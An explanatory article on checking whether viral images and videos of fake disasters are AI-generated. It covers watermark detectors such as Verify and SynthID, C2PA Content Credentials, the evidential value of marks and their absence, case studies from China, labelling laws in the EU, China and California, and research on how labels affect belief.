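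OpenAI also opened a public website called Verify. Users can upload an image, audio file or PDF, and the tool checks for a SynthID mark or a provenance record from OpenAI. If it finds neither, it gives no verdict. Fact-checkers and newsrooms that need to check many files can apply for higher limits on an automated version.

Verify recognises only OpenAI's marks, although Google's pictures also carry SynthID. Google's chatbot Gemini recognises only Google's marks. If a checker tries one tool and finds nothing, the picture could still have been made with the other company's generator or a third company's.

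Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) used Verify to check a video posted on X on 30 September 2026, which showed a police officer freeing a bear cub from a concrete highway barrier. The fact-checker, Sarah Thompson, uploaded a still, and Verify found a SynthID mark. Hive's detector also rated the video 92.7% likely to be AI-generated. Thompson concluded that the video was made with OpenAI's tools.

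That conclusion probably goes a little too far. OpenAI has discontinued its video generator, Sora, and lists no current watermark for video. Someone may have made a still picture in ChatGPT and animated it with another company's program, and the mark may have survived in at least one frame. The finding would still be good evidence that the scene was synthetic, but it would not identify the program that made the video.

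Fabricated events also appear as text, where watermarks work less well. Since October 2026 ChatGPT has watermarked the text it writes for users in the EU, using a secret key to slightly shift its random choices between words. OpenAI tested this in all 24 official EU languages with the false alarm rate set at 1%. Before it strengthened the weaker signals, the detection rate ranged from 42.2% for Romanian to 69.0% for Spanish. At those rates, the detector would be 42 to 69 times as likely to flag marked text as other text. But the EU's code of practice exempts texts shorter than about 150 words, which includes most posts announcing an explosion. Only approved institutions can use OpenAI's text detector, so someone who reads a rumour on a phone can't check it this way.

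### Content Credentials

Content Credentials are the most widely used kind of provenance record. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes technology companies, camera makers and news organisations. A record comes about in these steps:

1. The camera or program lists facts about the file, such as the device, the time, the edits, and whether an AI model generated the picture.
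2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image data, and adds this to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate identifies the owner of the key, which is usually the maker of the camera or software, or a news organisation.
4. If someone edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a signed entry of its own, which refers back to the earlier record.
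5. A viewer opens the file in a checking tool. The tool recalculates the hash, tests the signature and looks up whether the signer is on a list of trusted ones.

A viewer can find out who signed the file, what they recorded about it, and whether anyone has changed it since. If someone paints smoke over a roof in a program that doesn't support the standard, the hash no longer matches and the tool reports a problem. The certificate usually carries a company's name, so the viewer may not learn who took the picture.

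Cameras use the same system to show that a picture is genuine. Leica sold the first camera with built-in Content Credentials in 2023, and Sony, Nikon and Canon have since added them to some models. In 2025 Google began attaching them to every photograph taken with its Pixel 10 phone. Reuters and Canon have tested the system on pictures from Ukraine. The BBC has used it to publish its journalists' checks alongside a few pictures and videos.

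A picture desk could ask for the signed original and compare it with the version an agency supplied. This request would have been useful with SalamPix, the agency whose Iran pictures *Der Spiegel* withdrew, because a photographer whose only source is a platform run by the Revolutionary Guards can't produce a camera file.

The signature is only as reliable as the device. In 2025 a photographer found a flaw that let a Nikon camera sign a picture it hadn't taken, and Nikon suspended its service and revoked the certificates. A camera without such a flaw will still sign a photograph of a staged scene, or of a screen showing a fake explosion. Picture desks still need to compare the picture with the place it is supposed to show and ask for the frames taken just before and after it.

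Records are also easy to lose. A screenshot contains none of the original's metadata, and many websites discard metadata when they process an upload. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) summarises an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who uploaded files with standard provenance signals to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 61% of the files as AI-made, and commonly stripped the signals from the uploaded copies. The absence of a record in a picture downloaded from social media is therefore almost no evidence of the picture's origin.

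### What a mark is worth, and what its absence is worth

Detecting a watermark is strong evidence that an AI tool handled the file. If a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of one in a million, the likelihood ratio is 900,000. That ratio applies only to whether the tool handled the file, while a checker usually wants to know whether somebody invented the scene. OpenAI warns that a mark does not show how much of a picture its tools generated or edited. A genuine photograph can acquire one if the photographer tidies it up in ChatGPT.

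Suppose that 60% of the invented pictures in circulation come from generators whose marks a checker can read, and that the mark survives in 80% of those. The checker then finds a mark in 48% of invented pictures. Suppose also that 1% of genuine photographs carry a mark because someone tidied them up with AI. A mark then has a likelihood ratio of 48 in favour of an invented scene. For a picture with a 20% chance of being invented, or odds of 1 to 4, the new odds are

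1/4 × 48 = 12

which is a probability of 92%. If the checker finds no mark, the ratio is 52% to 99%:

1/4 × 0.52/0.99 ≈ 0.13

The probability drops only from 20% to about 12%. If forgers switch to unmarked generators and checkers can then find a mark in only 10% of fabricated pictures, not finding one lowers the probability only to 18.5%. These inputs are hypothetical, but the imbalance would remain under any realistic ones, because files lack marks for so many ordinary reasons.

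A fabricated image or video may have no AI mark because its maker used an old model or one that adds no marks. Some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1, have downloadable weights, and Wu and colleagues point out that a hosted service's controls don't apply to people who run these models on their own computers. In other cases, heavy cropping, compression or later editing may have destroyed the mark, while misattributed footage never had an AI mark.

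A watermark's value as evidence also depends on what someone needs to decide. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Gets Serious About Detecting Fake Images* (2026) mentions a photography competition that disqualified its winner after a SynthID mark was found in the picture. Where the rules forbid AI tools, the mark is almost enough to decide the case. A news editor with a marked picture of a fire still has to find out whether the AI tool added the flames or only brightened the sky.

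Evidence other than a watermark can often show whether a pictured event happened. Annie Lab found a SynthID watermark in a picture of a Hong Kong legislator supposedly squatting on her seat as she spoke. The watermark showed that an AI model had altered the picture, and the legislature's own recording showed that she had been sitting normally. Factly's *An AI-generated video is falsely shared as a real incident* used SynthID to identify a video of a collapsing rope bridge in Bali as AI-generated, and also searched for credible news reports of such an accident and found none.

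### The Chongqing bridge video

The detained Chongqing publisher had labelled the video of the bridge collapse as AI-made. A viewer who noticed the label could still have believed the report, because people also use AI to illustrate real events that nobody filmed. The viral clip of the real collapse in Jiangsu, for example, was probably also made with AI. Viewers of the Chongqing video needed to be told that no bridge had collapsed.

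Chinese law treats the false report as the offence. 华龙网's *公安部网安局公布2026年度使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言10起典型案例* (2026), a police notice on a Chongqing news site, quotes the provisions. People who disturb public order by deliberately spreading rumours or false reports of dangers, epidemics, disasters or police incidents face five to ten days' detention and possibly a fine of up to 1,000 yuan, or a lighter penalty in minor cases. Those who seriously disrupt public order can go to prison for up to three years, or for three to seven years if the consequences are serious. Police in Sichuan province warn that AI is no "shield" for people who spread rumours (Jiang, 2026, *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content*).

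The case for punishing a labelled fake is strongest when the fake sends people looking for help or changes what they do. On 26 April 2026, shortly before the May Day holiday, a video showed the glass bridge at Zhangjiajie in Hunan breaking and tourists falling from it. Many people phoned the site to ask if the bridge had collapsed, according to 视界网's *净网专项行动：网警查处2起利用AI工具编造涉张家界景区的谣言案* (2026). Police found that a man surnamed Ma had made the video with AI to gain followers, and they took criminal measures against him. The report does not mention a label, but a small one would not have helped ticket holders who saw the clip in a relative's message.

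The objection to imposing the same penalty with or without a label is that publishers then have less reason to add one. X's rule for war videos withholds payments only from users who fail to disclose AI use. That encourages labelling, but it also leaves a labelled report of an invented missile strike eligible for payment. A law could combine the two approaches by reducing the penalty for labelled content without removing it, and by exempting obvious fiction.

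Viewers also miss visible labels. On 20 July 2026 Qianlong, a Beijing news site, carried a correction of a video in which a bus broke through the railing of the Nansha Bridge in Guangdong and a van then fell on top of it. The clip had drawn attention despite a visible mark from Doubao, a Chinese AI assistant, and a misshapen character in the bridge's name. Traffic on the real bridge was normal. Annie Lab's *AI video made with Google model confused internet users* (2025) describes a clip of a motorcyclist falling into a flooded pothole behind a television reporter. Many people took it for real news from Mexico City despite the logo of Google's video generator in the corner.

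A description is even easier to leave behind than a logo, because people can copy a video without the text of the post. *AI Video Shows Glass Bridge Collapsing After Woman Falls* (Schenk, 2025) traced a viral video to a self-described AI creator whose own post said that he had made it with AI for entertainment.

### The labelling laws

By early December 2026, the EU, China and California all had laws on marking AI-generated images and video, though some requirements had not yet taken effect.

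| Place | Who must act | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | companies that provide AI generators | mark output so that software can recognise it | 2 August 2026, with extra time for older systems |
| EU | people and bodies that use AI professionally | disclose deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| China | generators, platforms and users | add visible and hidden labels, check for them, declare AI content | 1 September 2025 |
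| California | generators with over a million monthly users | embed hidden marks, offer visible ones, provide a free checking tool | 2 August 2026 |
| California | large online platforms | show users the provenance data in a file | 1 January 2027 |
| California | makers of cameras and phones | offer to embed provenance data | 1 January 2028 |

The European duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act. It exempts tools that only help with standard editing from the duty to add machine-readable marks, and it allows a lighter form of disclosure for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to change one of its dates, giving companies with generators on the market before 2 August until 2 December to add the marks.

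The European duty to disclose deepfakes does not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A European who, like the resident of Linhe, faked a picture of a local hospital on fire for amusement would probably not have to disclose it under Article 50 of the Act. The company behind the editing tool would still have to mark the picture, and national laws on false alarms would still apply.

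A Chinese regulation of November 2022 required clear labels on AI-made content that could be mistaken for real. Since September 2025, AI generators have also had to put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for that label and tell viewers when they find it, and users must declare AI content when they post it. In April 2026 the internet regulator penalised the apps CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina for failing to label AI content properly, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026).

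Fabricated stories continued to appear anyway. Jiang reports that a worker in Datong used AI to produce text and video about an invented workshop explosion at his own company. A woman in Sichuan published AI-written crime stories for nearly a year and earned 15 yuan, about two dollars. Police said she had asked the chatbot for news "based on verifiable evidence" and believed its stories were true. A duty to label doesn't deter someone who thinks she is passing on real news, although an automatic label might have warned her readers.

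California's law was first due to take effect in January 2026, but the legislature postponed the generators' duties to August and added duties for platforms and camera makers. The platform duty addresses the weakness that Rijsbosch and colleagues measured, because it covers records that survive until upload and then disappear. It can't help with a file that arrives as a screenshot. The United States has no federal equivalent, though the AI Labeling Act, a bill introduced in 2023, would have required clear and lasting disclosures.

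### Whether labels change belief and sharing

Platforms can label a post by its method, as in "made with AI", or by its likely effect, as in "this may mislead you". Wittenberg and colleagues compared the two, according to LeeYouk. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but a label that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to share or react to them. Labels that warned of the risk of being misled, with or without the AI label, were better at discouraging sharing. To slow the spread of a post about a fabricated event, a platform therefore has to address the claim itself, so someone has to check it first.

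AI labels can also mislead people about whether a claim is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images. But the labels also made them more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images. People were using the label to judge the claim as well as the image. In a breaking story, this would make misattributed footage more convincing, because it correctly carries no AI label.

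Because labelling is incomplete, a missing label is weak evidence that a picture is genuine. In the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified carried a platform's label. Suppose a viewer thinks a picture is equally likely to be a deepfake or a genuine photograph. If genuine photographs almost never get labels, the lack of a label should lower the estimated chance of a deepfake only from 50% to 40%.

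People who use AI honestly have a reason not to disclose it. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments and found that disclosing AI use reduced trust in whoever disclosed it, even when disclosure was compulsory. Altay and Gilardi linked distrust of headlines labelled as AI-made to readers' assumption that no human had been involved. LeeYouk interviewed a magazine creator who used AI to extend pictures to fit a layout but did not disclose it, fearing that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-made and scroll past.

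More detailed disclosure may help viewers notice partial edits, although the evidence is thin. LeeYouk built an experimental feed in which creators mark the altered parts of a picture and explain what they changed and why. Viewers can inspect that record and blur the generated regions. Fifteen creators and 15 viewers tried it with pictures related to the war between the United States and Iran. Viewers reported noticing partial edits more often, but those who approved of a disclosure did not always trust what the picture showed. Their caution was reasonable, because a creator can describe every edit honestly and still be wrong about which city was hit.
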